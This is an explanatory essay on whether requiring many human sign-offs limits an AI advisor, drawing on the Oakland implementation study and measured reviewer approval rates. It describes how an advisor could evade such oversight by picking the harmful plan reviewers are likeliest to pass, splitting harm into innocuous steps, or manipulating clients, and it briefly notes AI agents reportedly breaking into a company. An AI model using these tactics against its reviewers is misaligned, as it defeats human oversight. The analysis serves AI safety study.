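# Sequential approvals as a limit on AI advisors, and how correlated reviewers weaken it

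## AI advisors and the argument from many approvals

An AI advisor is an AI system that can affect the world only through recommendations that people may accept or refuse. It can write a report, answer a question or propose a plan, but a person has to carry out any action, such as moving money, signing a contract or shutting down a machine. People who study the risks of very capable AI disagree about how much safety this restriction provides. Some think it is a serious limit, because an advisor can achieve no more than people will agree to do for it. Others think a capable enough system can gain power through any output that people act on, including plain text.

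The argument from many approvals belongs to the first view. Large plans in companies and governments usually need the consent of many people, any of whom can say no. If each of them might well refuse, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them say yes shrinks fast as their number grows. A harmful plan that started with an advisor would therefore almost always be rejected. The arithmetic is correct, but real approvals may not fit it, above all because reviewers who read the same documents, and often consult the same AI, may not decide independently.

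### Where advice ends and action begins

The nearest older term for an AI advisor is "oracle". According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name for a superintelligent system that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer 2011 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, describes a confined system that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only by text. It distinguishes oracles from "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals. "AI advisor" is a broader term, since an advisor need not be superintelligent or confined. A commercial chatbot that has read a company's accounts qualifies if it can only give advice about them.

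The opposite of an advisor is an agent that acts through tools. Steven Byrnes described the difference in his essay *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, whose argument he no longer stands by. Besides answering questions, he wrote, an agent might send emails or control actuators such as motors and valves. A reader asked him about a voice assistant such as Siri that could report the weather and also, on request, phone the emergency services. Byrnes answered that this would definitely be an agent. A system stops being a mere advisor once its output takes effect without anybody's further decision, even if, as in this case, the user asked for the effect.

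In the same essay, Byrnes argued that the most general systems should be allowed to do nothing except put pixels on a screen, partly because outside auditors would have some chance of checking such a simple rule. That is an advantage, but the rule covers only half of the definition. An auditor can check what a system is connected to much more easily than whether the people reading the screen are still deciding anything. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that humans who remain technically in the loop may make little difference in practice.

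In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman imagine two ways a company could use AI. In the "AI Advisor" model, the company's leaders use AI to simulate the effects of decisions and to get suggestions, and the system explains how each suggestion would improve something people can measure. Their example is selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the "AI CEO" model, the strategy has no compact justification, so people have to follow it blindly, and keep following it, to get the benefits. It is like a chess program's queen sacrifice, where the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. Both models could use the same software, so a company drifts from the first to the second if its managers stop reading the explanations.

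### Who thinks the limit is real, and who doubts it

Barak and Edelman grant that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They doubt that it would have a decisive advantage over people with capable AI helpers, because events that unfold over years and involve many unpredictable people are close to chaotic, so extra reasoning power improves foresight less and less. They also think it unlikely that savvy corporate boards would trust an AI chief executive blindly. They are sceptical about social manipulation too, since greater intelligence can be little help in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy.

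They support the general point with scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above it. So the people who run large organisations are not the ones with the highest measured ability. This is decent evidence about who becomes a leader, but weak evidence about how far a system well outside the human range could move a committee. The dog is also a poor stand-in for a finance director, because an advisor would persuade through things like a forecast of savings, which a finance director can read and a dog cannot.

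Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on institutions. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect capability to keep growing and want safety efforts to focus on keeping it from turning into power. They argue in part that consequential decisions already have several layers of protection, from financial controls to safety regulation. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds a reason to expect this protection to last: many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

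An approval chain, the sequence of sign-offs that a plan must pass, is only partly a limit outside the AI system. A better advisor faces as many reviewers as a worse one, but it may convince each of them more often. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is a forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They are also unimpressed by tests of AI persuasion in which the subject risks nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that goes to charity. The forecast covers less than it seems to, because a reviewer who misunderstands a plan and thinks it is good does not feel that approving it goes against her interests.

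Narayanan and Kapoor argue against requiring a person to review every decision an AI system makes. In most settings, they say, either the reviewer would end up approving decisions without really checking them or a less careful competitor would win. They prefer to combine human review with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. Their position therefore supports a few serious approvals on large decisions and gives reason to be wary of long chains of routine ones.

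In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority. He argues that the need for speed will push missile defence and high-frequency trading towards automatic control, but that strategic decisions leave time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options instead. However, he grants that the line between oracle and agent can blur, because an oracle inevitably affects the world through its clients' actions. He also explains how an advisor could become manipulative without anyone intending it.

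His point is easiest to see in symbols. Call the chance that a client accepts a piece of advice *a*, the value of the outcome if the client accepts *V*, and the value if the client refuses *W*. The expected result of giving the advice is then

*a* × *V* + (1 − *a*) × *W*.

An advisor trained to make this whole sum as large as possible can increase it by raising *a* wherever *V* is larger than *W*, and it can raise *a* by playing down costs and risks. If developers reward the advisor only for *V*, the value of the outcome given acceptance, it has nothing to gain from pushing the client. Drexler recommends rewarding only *V* but admits that competition may favour training on the whole sum, because advice that appeals to clients sells. The chance that a reviewer approves therefore depends partly on the reviewer and partly on what the advisor's developers rewarded.

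Those who doubt the argument start with persuasion. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists social engineering, the manipulation of people rather than machines, as an oracle's most dangerous tool. It illustrates this danger with a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly and at high speed, and who can guess each listener's weaknesses and exploit rivalries inside an institution. Even without persuading anyone, an oracle could hand over brilliant technology with hidden "poison pills", or become so useful that nobody dares to turn it off. Drexler reports a related worry from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that a question-answering system might recruit human beings as unwitting tools. The word "unwitting" is important because a person can be a safeguard against a plan only if she has some chance of noticing what is wrong with it.

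The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the doubters their best-known evidence. He played an AI confined to a box, and other people played gatekeepers, each of whom would receive $10 for keeping him in. By argument alone, he got out in three of five attempts. Strikingly, people whose only task was to refuse gave in to text from someone of ordinary human intelligence. But five attempts are very few, and the stakes were tiny. The experiment also leaves open how an AI would fare when it needs many approvals, because he faced one gatekeeper at a time. Taken at face value, his success rate of three in five would get him past ten gatekeepers who decide independently about six times in a thousand.

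Yudkowsky also makes a more theoretical objection in his essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, as summarised by LessWrong. He argues that to give correct answers, an oracle must pick out true beliefs from a vast number of false ones. This is a goal-directed search that more computing power would help, so an oracle could have reason to acquire resources even though nobody built it to act. If he is right, "advice only" describes what a system can output but reveals little about its aims. The argument gives a reason to expect harmful plans from an advisor, but it doesn't address whether people would carry them out.

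The doubters still see some value in the restriction. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* counts oracles as strictly safer than AI systems that can act freely, and recommends further precautions. The two camps are also largely answering different questions. The doubters make a good case that a capable advisor could get someone to do something harmful, while the argument from many approvals is about whether it could get everyone on a long list to agree. The examples of the gatekeepers and the dog with the bone can't settle that second question.

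### Ten sign-offs at an electricity company

Suppose an AI advisor recommends that a regional electricity company close two of its three control rooms, dismiss the crews who can operate substations by hand, and run the whole network through one software contract. The advisor presents this as a way to save money, but it would leave the region unable to restore power after a serious fault.

Under the company's rules, a change of this size needs ten sign-offs. A sign-off is a required approval from one person or office, and the plan stops without it. The ten reviewers are engineering, grid operations, legal, finance, security, procurement, personnel, regulatory compliance, the chief executive and the board. Each has an approval probability, which is the chance, from 0 to 1, that the reviewer approves this proposal. The example uses 0.5 for all ten, an illustrative value that nobody has measured,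 to keep the arithmetic simple.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The harmful plan needs many sign-offs.
2. Each sign-off is necessary, and the plan gets one try at each.
3. Each reviewer has a real chance of refusing.
4. The reviewers' decisions are independent: knowing how some of them decided does not change the probability that another approves.

Therefore the plan almost surely fails.

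The electricity company's reorganisation needs ten approvals, each with a probability of one half, so it would pass about once in a thousand tries (1/1,024). This calculation uses the product rule, the claim that a plan's chance of passing is the product of its approval probabilities. The rule is older than the debate about AI, and a 1973 study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, made it famous among students of government.

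Every premise can fail. The harm may not require the reorganisation. If the advisor could do as much damage by giving one engineer a wrong setting for one protective relay, a device that cuts off a faulty line, it would not have to pass a long chain of approvals. A refusal may not be final, because the chief executive can overrule the legal department or the advisor can keep revising and resubmitting the proposal. The personnel office may approve everything it receives. Its approval probability is then 1, which leaves the product unchanged, so the company effectively has nine sign-offs.

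The independence premise is the easiest to overlook, since an organisation chart doesn't show whether it holds. The doubters rely on a similar premise. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* includes a safeguard in which several different oracles that cannot communicate are asked the same question. A lie would then work only if they all told the same one, which is unlikely if they differ enough. The ten reviewers protect the electricity company for the same reason, provided that they also differ enough. But they all work for one firm, and they may all be reading the same proposal, written by the advisor. A company can arrange its reviews so that they depend less on each other, though this has drawbacks.

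The argument does not cover systems that can act without approval. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when, according to OpenAI, they broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### Probability, independence and correlation

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, so an example may help explain it. Suppose that over 1,000 working days, two colleagues, Ana and Ben, are each late on 100 days. Each therefore has a 0.1 probability of being late on a given day. How often are both late?

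The two rates are not enough to settle this. We also need a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. Suppose Ana drives from the north of the city and Ben cycles from the south. On the 100 days when Ana is late, Ben is late about one time in ten, the same as on any other day, so both are late on about 10 days. Their lateness is independent, meaning that knowing Ana is late doesn't change the probability that Ben is late.

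Now suppose they take the same unreliable train, and Ben is late on 60 of Ana's 100 late days. His overall rate is still 0.1, but his probability of being late *given that Ana is late* is 0.6. Both are late on 60 days, six times as many as before. Their latenesses are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together, because the train affects both, even though neither person influences the other. Similarly, keeping reviewers from discussing a case does little to make them independent if the same thing has persuaded them all.

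The rule that covers both situations is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

For a chain of reviewers it extends step by step:

P(all approve) = P(1st approves) × P(2nd approves, given the 1st did) × P(3rd approves, given the first two did) × …

and so on to the last reviewer. This formula is always right, whatever the reviewers are like. From the second onwards, each factor is a conditional approval probability, the chance that a reviewer approves given that all earlier reviewers did. What independence adds is permission to write each reviewer's ordinary approval probability in its place. Without independence the substitution can go badly wrong. Suppose that finance approves half of all comparable proposals, but nine in ten of those that engineering has already approved. If engineering approves half, the two together pass 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent, where simple multiplication of the halves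 predicts 25.

Correlation can also be negative. If two sisters share one car, one can't drive it while the other does. A board might grow suspicious of a large proposal that no department has questioned, and be more likely to refuse it. The plan is then even less likely to pass than the product rule implies. The worry about AI advisors concerns positive correlation, where reviewers tend to approve and refuse the same proposals.

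Checking reviewers two at a time is also not enough. Suppose three reviewers decide by two fair coin tosses. The first approves if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin lands heads, and the third if the coins match. Each approves half the time, and in any pair, knowing one reviewer's decision doesn't help predict the other's. But whenever the first two approve, both coins are heads, so the third approves too. All three therefore approve a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if they were fully independent. Reviewers who respond to whether others agree are fairly common, and premise 4 has to rule out that kind of dependence as well.

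Another difficulty is what a figure like 0.5 means. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for another purpose, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that a probability can express. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent. Whether the asteroid was on course to hit was already fixed, so the 2 per cent described the astronomers' ignorance, which further measurement would remove. When an analyst gives a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade, most of the uncertainty is about how events will turn out, and measuring more carefully now would not remove it.

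An approval probability of 0.5 can mean two different things. It may mean that each decision at the electricity company depends on details particular to that reviewer, such as how busy she is that week or which page she queries. The ten decisions are then plausibly independent, and the reorganisation passes about once in a thousand tries. Or it may mean that an outsider does not know whether the advisor's proposal is good enough to get past people like these. In that case, all ten reviewers approve if it is good enough and refuse otherwise, so the reorganisation passes half the time, even though each reviewer's approval probability is still 0.5.

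## Multiplying the odds: the Oakland study and its critics

The US Economic Development Administration began the Oakland programme in 1966. It hoped to ease unemployment and racial unrest in the city by paying for public works and lending to businesses, which would then hire unemployed people, most of them black. According to *Policy Implementation* (Ozgediz, 1976), the agency announced more than $23 million in grants and loans and estimated that they would directly create about 3,000 jobs. Three years later it had spent only $3 million, and the effect on employment was negligible.

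In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) tried to explain why so little had happened. As O’Toole recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the plan was to build a hangar and a terminal, with a lease to a private company that would expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, local people seemed to favour the project, and there was little conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes of the failure were "of a prosaic and everyday character". Many participants had to give their approval and then keep agreeing. They called this difficulty "the complexity of joint action".

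To show how much joint action the programme involved, Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, where it could not continue until somebody agreed to something. Some decisions needed the consent of several participants, so the total came to 70 separate agreements, which they called "clearances" (roughly, sign-offs). According to Contemporary Thinkers' *Implementation*, an online summary of the book, they left out the earlier stages in which officials created the policy and found the money.

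### Seventy agreements in a row

Suppose that a plan needs *n* agreements and that the participants decide independently. If the first participant agrees with probability *p*₁, the next with probability *p*₂, and so on, the product rule gives

P(plan passes) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If they all have the same approval probability *p*, the right-hand side is *p*ⁿ. The table shows the result for 70 agreements. Its last column gives the smallest number of agreements that brings a plan's chance of passing below one half.

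| Chance of each agreement | Chance of getting all 70 | Agreements that bring the chance below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 | 4 |

To find a number in the last column, look for the smallest *n* at which *p*ⁿ is less than 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* > log 0.5 / log *p*.

For *p* = 0.95, this is −0.693 divided by −0.0513, or about 13.5, so the plan's chance is above one half after 13 agreements and below it after 14. A shortcut without logarithms is to divide 0.7 by the chance of refusal and round up. It gives 70 instead of 69 for the top row and the right answer for the others.

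If a plan needs approval from 70 offices in a row and each agrees to nine requests in ten, only about one plan in 1,600 will get through, even though most people would call such offices cooperative. For a plan to have an even chance of getting all 70 approvals, each office has to agree about 99 times in 100. For a 90% chance, each can refuse only about once in 665 requests.

The electricity company's ten sign-offs are nearly as hard to get as 70 agreements with a probability of 0.9 each, because each reviewer has only a 0.5 chance of approving (0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001). In theory, a short chain of demanding reviewers can be about as hard to pass as a long chain of lenient ones.

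### Why anything works at all

Pressman and Wildavsky drew a gloomy conclusion, reflected in part of their book's subtitle, "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All". *Can Implementation Work?* (Hayes, 2001), a page for students of public policy, quotes them as writing that "the remarkable thing is that new programs work at all" and advising readers to expect new programmes to fail or, at best, to start slowly.

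Governments complete difficult programmes fairly often, although multiplying the odds suggests they should rarely succeed. A government that starts 1,000 programmes, each needing 70 independent agreements, should expect to complete fewer than one if each agreement has a probability of 0.9, and only about 28 if the probability is 0.95. Yet Hayes cites the Moon landing and Head Start, a federal preschool programme, as sound policies that officials carried out well. The Moon landing presumably needed far more than 70 agreements.

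One possible answer is that programmes succeed less often than people think, and a good deal of research was done in this spirit. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, describes an older view that officials would carry out a policy more or less automatically once a government had adopted it. Later scholars replied with detailed case studies of programmes that went wrong, and Najam treats the Oakland book as their most prominent work. He credits these scholars with showing that nobody can take implementation for granted, but also notes the criticism that their work was too pessimistic and too closely tied to particular cases. That criticism matters here because case studies of disappointing programmes can't establish what share of all programmes disappoint.

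A single failure is also weak evidence about the probabilities. Suppose one guess is that each of Oakland's 70 agreements had a probability of 0.9, and another is that each had a probability of 0.99. Failure was almost certain under the first guess and still slightly more likely than not under the second, so the programme's failure favours the lower guess by only about two to one. If a programme that needs 70 agreements succeeds, this favours the higher guess by nearly 800 to one. It would take about ten failures to cancel out one such success.

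O'Toole makes a related complaint that the book told a gripping story and then fitted a theory to it. The product rule does explain how a project with money and goodwill could fail. But the Oakland case was a weak test of the rule, because nearly any probability below 0.95 would have "predicted" the failure.

### Alexander's objections

Alexander (1989) examined the model more systematically in *Improbable Implementation*. He concluded that the "proof" depends on the model's assumptions and computations, that the probability estimates have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of implementation.

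The table shows that the plan's chance of passing depends heavily on the assumed chance of each agreement. Raising that chance from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the plan about 18 times as likely to pass, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 makes the plan about three million times as likely to pass. Yet an observer would find it hard to tell a 0.95 office from a 0.99 office. A 0.99 office would approve 20 requests in a row about 82 per cent of the time, but a 0.95 office would also do so about 36 per cent of the time. The observer would need a much longer record to be confident, and few offices keep one.

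The result also depends on whether one counts decision points or agreements. Someone who thinks 0.9 sounds generous might apply it to each of the 30 decision points in Oakland, which gives the programme a 4 per cent chance. Applying it to each of the 70 agreements instead gives 0.06 per cent. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they assume quite different levels of cooperation, since a chance of 0.9 for each agreement amounts to only about 0.78 for each decision point. Even so, someone who is guessing could easily choose 0.9 in both cases.

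Better evidence about the probabilities would help with these problems, but it would not help with the many government programmes that are not chains of agreements. In 1972 Congress required Head Start to make at least a tenth of its places available to children with disabilities, and many local programmes each had to apply the rule in their own area. If one of them did nothing, children elsewhere could still get places.

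Suppose each of 35 local programmes has a 0.8 chance of complying. On average, 28 will comply, which most observers would call a reasonable success. If the law had instead required all 35 to comply before any child could have a place, its chance of working would have been about 0.0004.

Ozgediz studied this Head Start policy through interviews with the directors of 35 local programmes in 1974. Success in carrying out the policy increased with both a programme's potential to do so and the effort it made. Models that added these two influences did better than models in which they interacted. In an additive model, a programme can make up for a poor starting position with more effort, whereas in an approval chain, extra enthusiasm from nine reviewers can't make up for a refusal from the tenth. The sample was small and covered only one policy, so it can't show how common each pattern is, but it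 does show that the approval chain isn't the only way to describe how a government gets something done.

Alexander also suggests that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another. Elinor Bowen had already relaxed the assumption of independence in a 1982 reply to the Oakland book. Depending on one another might help because, if a city council and a port authority will need each other's consent again next year, each has a reason to be accommodating this year. The same ties that help a jobs programme win approval may also lead ten reviewers to approve a harmful plan.

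Given these objections, a tiny product of guessed probabilities shouldn't be treated as a finding about the world. But approval chains may still be hard to pass, because the true probabilities could be lower than the guesses as well as higher.

### From Oakland to the electricity company

The argument about AI advisors has the same weakness. If multiplying ten guesses gives one in 1,024, either the plan is very hard to pass or the guesses are wrong. A person can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, a mistake that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. The electricity company's reorganisation would pass about 3 per cent of the time if each approval had a probability of 0.7, about 35 per cent at 0.9, and about 60 per cent at 0.95. So a reader who thinks that most departments would approve a well-presented cost saving has no reason to accept the figure of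 one in a thousand.

The Oakland case also supports the argument less well than it first appears. The argument depends on reviewers rejecting harmful plans. In Oakland, the participants mostly seemed to like the project, but it came to almost nothing because so many of them had to agree and stay in agreement. This friction slows down useful plans as well as harmful ones. It gives some protection against an AI advisor's bad ideas, but it doesn't depend on anybody noticing that they are bad, and a determined sponsor may be able to overcome it. Hayes gives the example of Robert Moses, the New York official who built highways, parks and housing on a huge scale. In Hayes's telling, Moses could build almost anything, whether or not the policy behind it was well made, and he did not have to answer for the side effects. Moses is only one exceptional official, but his example suggests that the chance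 of getting through an approval chain can depend more on who is pushing than on what the plan would do.

We can check the guesses against plans whose fate is already known. Suppose the electricity company's records show that half of its past reorganisations passed all ten sign-offs. If the reviewers decide independently, an approval probability of 0.5 can't be right for ordinary proposals, because only about one in a thousand would have passed. The figure that fits is about 0.93, since 0.93 to the tenth power is roughly one half. The typical reviewer therefore refuses only about one ordinary proposal in fifteen.

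Defending 0.5 as the figure for *harmful* proposals now requires the much more specific claim that all ten reviewers, including personnel and procurement, can tell this reorganisation from an ordinary one well enough to refuse it half the time. That seems doubtful. Engineering and grid operations might well see the danger in dismissing the crews who can operate substations by hand. The other departments might see only a cost saving. If only engineering and grid operations approve with probability 0.5 and the other eight treat the plan like any other, it passes about one time in seven. If nobody notices anything unusual, it passes half the time, as ordinary reorganisations do.

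Even this check is incomplete, because the figure of 0.93 assumes that the reviewers decide independently. Reviewers who each approve only half of all proposals, but always the same half, would produce the same record of finished projects. To tell the two cases apart, the managers would need to know how often each reviewer refuses and whether the reviewers refuse the same proposals.

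## How likely one reviewer is to refuse

The argument from many approvals depends on each reviewer having a real chance of refusing a harmful plan. That chance depends on which proposals one counts. A reviewer's approval rate for harmful proposals may be quite different from her rate for all proposals. It may be different again for harmful proposals that a capable advisor has picked because she is likely to approve them. The argument works only if this last rate is low, but most organisations record at most the overall rate.

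A reviewer's overall approval rate is a poor guide to its separate rates for harmful and sound proposals. Suppose that the electricity company's security office reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful, and approves 98 per cent of the sound ones. Its overall approval rate is 96 per cent if it refuses all the harmful proposals and 98 per cent if it approves them all. The rates for a perfect safeguard and a useless one therefore differ by only two percentage points, and a small change in the quality of the sound proposals could easily hide that difference.

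### Approval rates in two working systems

American police often need a judge's permission before they search a home or a phone. An officer submits a sworn statement, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. There was little data on how often judges refuse before *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), which studied about 33,500 applications that officers in Utah submitted between March 2017 and January 2020. The state's electronic system recorded to the second when a judge opened and decided each application. Judges approved 93 per cent of applications at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took about three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

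The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study used inaccurate data and flawed methods, and put the average review at about 12 minutes (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). An average of 12 minutes and a median of three can both be right, because a few very long reviews raise the average without changing the median. The judiciary's quoted remarks don't include a different approval rate.

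A high approval rate may simply reflect good applications. Officers learn what judges expect and have good reason to meet that standard, because a refusal delays them. De Figueiredo and colleagues accept that this may explain much of their result, and they had no independent measure of how many applications deserved to pass. They also think judges who work this fast miss some weak applications.

Some judges approved nearly every warrant application, while others in the same district approved less than 80 per cent. If judges in one district receive applications of similar quality, either the strict ones are refusing sound applications or the lenient ones are approving weak ones. The researchers also read 231 approved applications, chosen at random, and found that several gave very little justification. In one case, police had found a stolen gun under a car seat and obtained permission to take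 DNA from two suspects, although the application did not explain how DNA would help. Another warrant, approved in a minute or less, named no person or place and allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone", so on its face it covered anyone's.

These examples show that judges approve some bad applications, but not what share of the bad ones they approve. Estimating that share would also require reading the applications that judges refused, which the researchers could not obtain.

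The other system is Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. It acts through tools, so it is not an AI advisor, but each permission request works much like a sign-off. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to the company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly half of the users of the command-line version had also written at least one rule approving certain commands in advance. For those commands, their approval probability is 1 and they no longer count as reviewers.

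Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click without reading, though it grants that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The company published the figure to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in making manual approval look weak. The same post gives a more useful figure: users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. The same kind of user, with the same software, refused whole plans about 13 times as often as single commands. Some of these users presumably just wanted the work done differently. Even so, people who rarely refuse one kind of request may often refuse another, which is a reason not to treat an approval probability as a fixed trait of a person.

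### How often people catch a bad proposal

To measure how often a reviewer approves bad proposals, researchers need to know which proposals are bad without relying on the reviewer. They have either gone back over old decisions or planted errors themselves.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, reviewed decisions by the Superior Court of Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued when the other side never responds. The cases were brought by companies that buy old debts and sue to collect them, and trained law students checked each file against the legal requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a defect that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and the court rejected none of those six.

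Six cases are very few. A court that refused a third of such requests would still approve six in a row about 9 per cent of the time, but one that refused half, as each reviewer does in the electricity company example, would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, and a file averages about 55 pages, so it isn't surprising that they miss things.

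The same researchers then ran an experiment with 66 other law students. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone, and the others had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and cited passages in the file. Students working alone made 11 reviews of cases with a defect that should have ruled out a judgment, and they rejected eight of them. The assisted students rejected nine of 11. A difference of one review is too small to show that the assistant helped with serious defects, but the assistant did make students faster and more accurate over all the requirements together.

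Comparing the court with the unaided students is more informative. Both groups looked for the same defects in the same kind of file, but the students had more than twice as long and no backlog. They were also more willing to reject cases in general, and wrongly found a serious defect in 18 per cent of the cases that had none. A reviewer may refuse more bad proposals partly because they refuse more proposals of every kind, which an organisation may not tolerate for long.

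Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and planted one clearly dangerous command among the permission requests in each session. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after a tester had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so the danger was usually detectable. However, the testers were working in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, and people may take more care with their own files.

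Reviewers also catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and made some wrong. Workers caught 82 per cent of the errors in which the digits did not match the table, and about 77 per cent of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of those in which the figure was in the right place but broke the rules about what counts as a company's emissions, even though a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen.

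The table shows what some of these results would mean for a plan that needs ten sign-offs from such people, if they decided independently.

| Reviewers and what they were checking | Share who refused | Chance of passing ten of them |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues: wrong digits | 82% | 1 in 28 million |
| Worledge and colleagues: serious legal defect, students without AI | 73% | 1 in 440,000 |
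| Beck and colleagues: figure that breaks the rules | 31% | 1 in 41 |
| Anthropic: dangerous command, all testers | 14% | 1 in 4 |
| Anthropic: dangerous command, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 3 in 5 |

None of these people were reviewing corporate reorganisations, so the last column is only an illustration. Still, the range is too wide for a single figure for "the chance that a reviewer refuses a harmful plan" to mean much. Ten sign-offs are more than enough when faults are obvious and reviewers have time to look, but they stop fewer than half of the plans when reviewers are tired.

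Beck and colleagues also tested what makes people more careful. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Workers rejected fewer wrong figures when they had to type in the right one. Many organisations similarly require a reviewer to write down her reasons if she refuses, but only to sign if she approves.

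How an AI presents its case also affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly from Google DeepMind asked online workers to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Working alone, people were right 75 per cent of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 88 per cent of the time. People shown the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence relied on it too much, including when it was wrong, but those shown only its search results and quoted evidence did not.

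An advisor's proposal normally includes an explanation and a recommendation, which makes it closer to the version that misled people. It may not mislead a reviewer who can easily check the explanation. The assistant in the Los Angeles experiment also gave explanations and recommendations, but it cited the passages it relied on, and Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of its mistakes. An electricity company could ask its advisor for similar citations, though these would help only with claims that a document in the file can confirm or contradict. When several reviewers depend on the same AI, they may also all make the same mistake.

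### When the advisor chooses the plan

An advisor might pick the errors that people are most likely to miss, which the researchers who planted errors had no reason to do.

Suppose that five different reorganisations would each leave the region unable to restore power, and that the head of engineering would approve them with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80. An advisor that can predict her reactions will propose the last plan, which she approves 80 per cent of the time. If the company tested her with one of the five at random, she would approve it only 30 per cent of the time, so the test could make the managers feel safer than they are. An advisor that identifies the last plan only half the time, and otherwise picks one of the five at random, would still get her approval 55 per cent of the time.

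This happens whenever the candidates differ, because the highest of several numbers is above their average unless they are all equal. With more candidates, it is more likely that at least one will appeal to the reviewer. So an advisor that can think of many ways to do the same damage is more dangerous than one that can think of only a few, even if it is no better at arguing for any of them.

This can happen even if the advisor has no hidden aim. As Drexler points out about training, if developers reward an advisor when clients accept its advice, it can learn to favour whatever clients accept. A person can also do the selecting. For example, a manager might ask the advisor for ten options and forward the one that reviewers are least likely to stop, and she may have no idea that it is harmful.

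A chain of reviewers limits selection because one plan has to satisfy all of them. Suppose that engineering would approve its favourite plan with probability 0.80, but legal would approve it with probability only 0.10. If they decide independently, both will approve it 8 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.10). A compromise that engineering approves with probability 0.40 and legal with probability 0.50 would pass 20 per cent of the time, so the advisor does better to propose the compromise. But engineering is only half as likely to approve the compromise as its favourite. The more the reviewers differ in what they object to, the less the advisor gains from choosing among plans. This is a good reason to value a varied group of reviewers, but it doesn't apply if they all look for the same things.

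Several police officers in Utah told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they knew which judges to avoid and often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. The researchers also saw strong signs of this in the data around judges' shift changes. An advisor would instead choose a proposal to suit the reviewer, but both kinds of selection raise the chance of approval without improving what is submitted. The officers' selection also makes the judges' approval rates harder to compare. If officers save their weakest applications for lenient judges, those judges are even more lenient than their approval rates suggest.

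### Steps that look harmless

Some harmful plans are hard to refuse because no single part is harmful. In the electricity company's reorganisation, closing two control rooms may be acceptable while crews can still operate substations by hand, and dismissing those crews may be acceptable while three control rooms remain. The region loses its ability to recover from a serious fault only if the company does both and also depends on one software contract.

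If all ten reviewers receive the whole plan, any of them could notice this. But a large organisation often sends each department only the part that concerns it. The personnel office then checks whether the redundancies follow company policy, and procurement checks whether the software contract is good value. Both may do this carefully and correctly, and approve.

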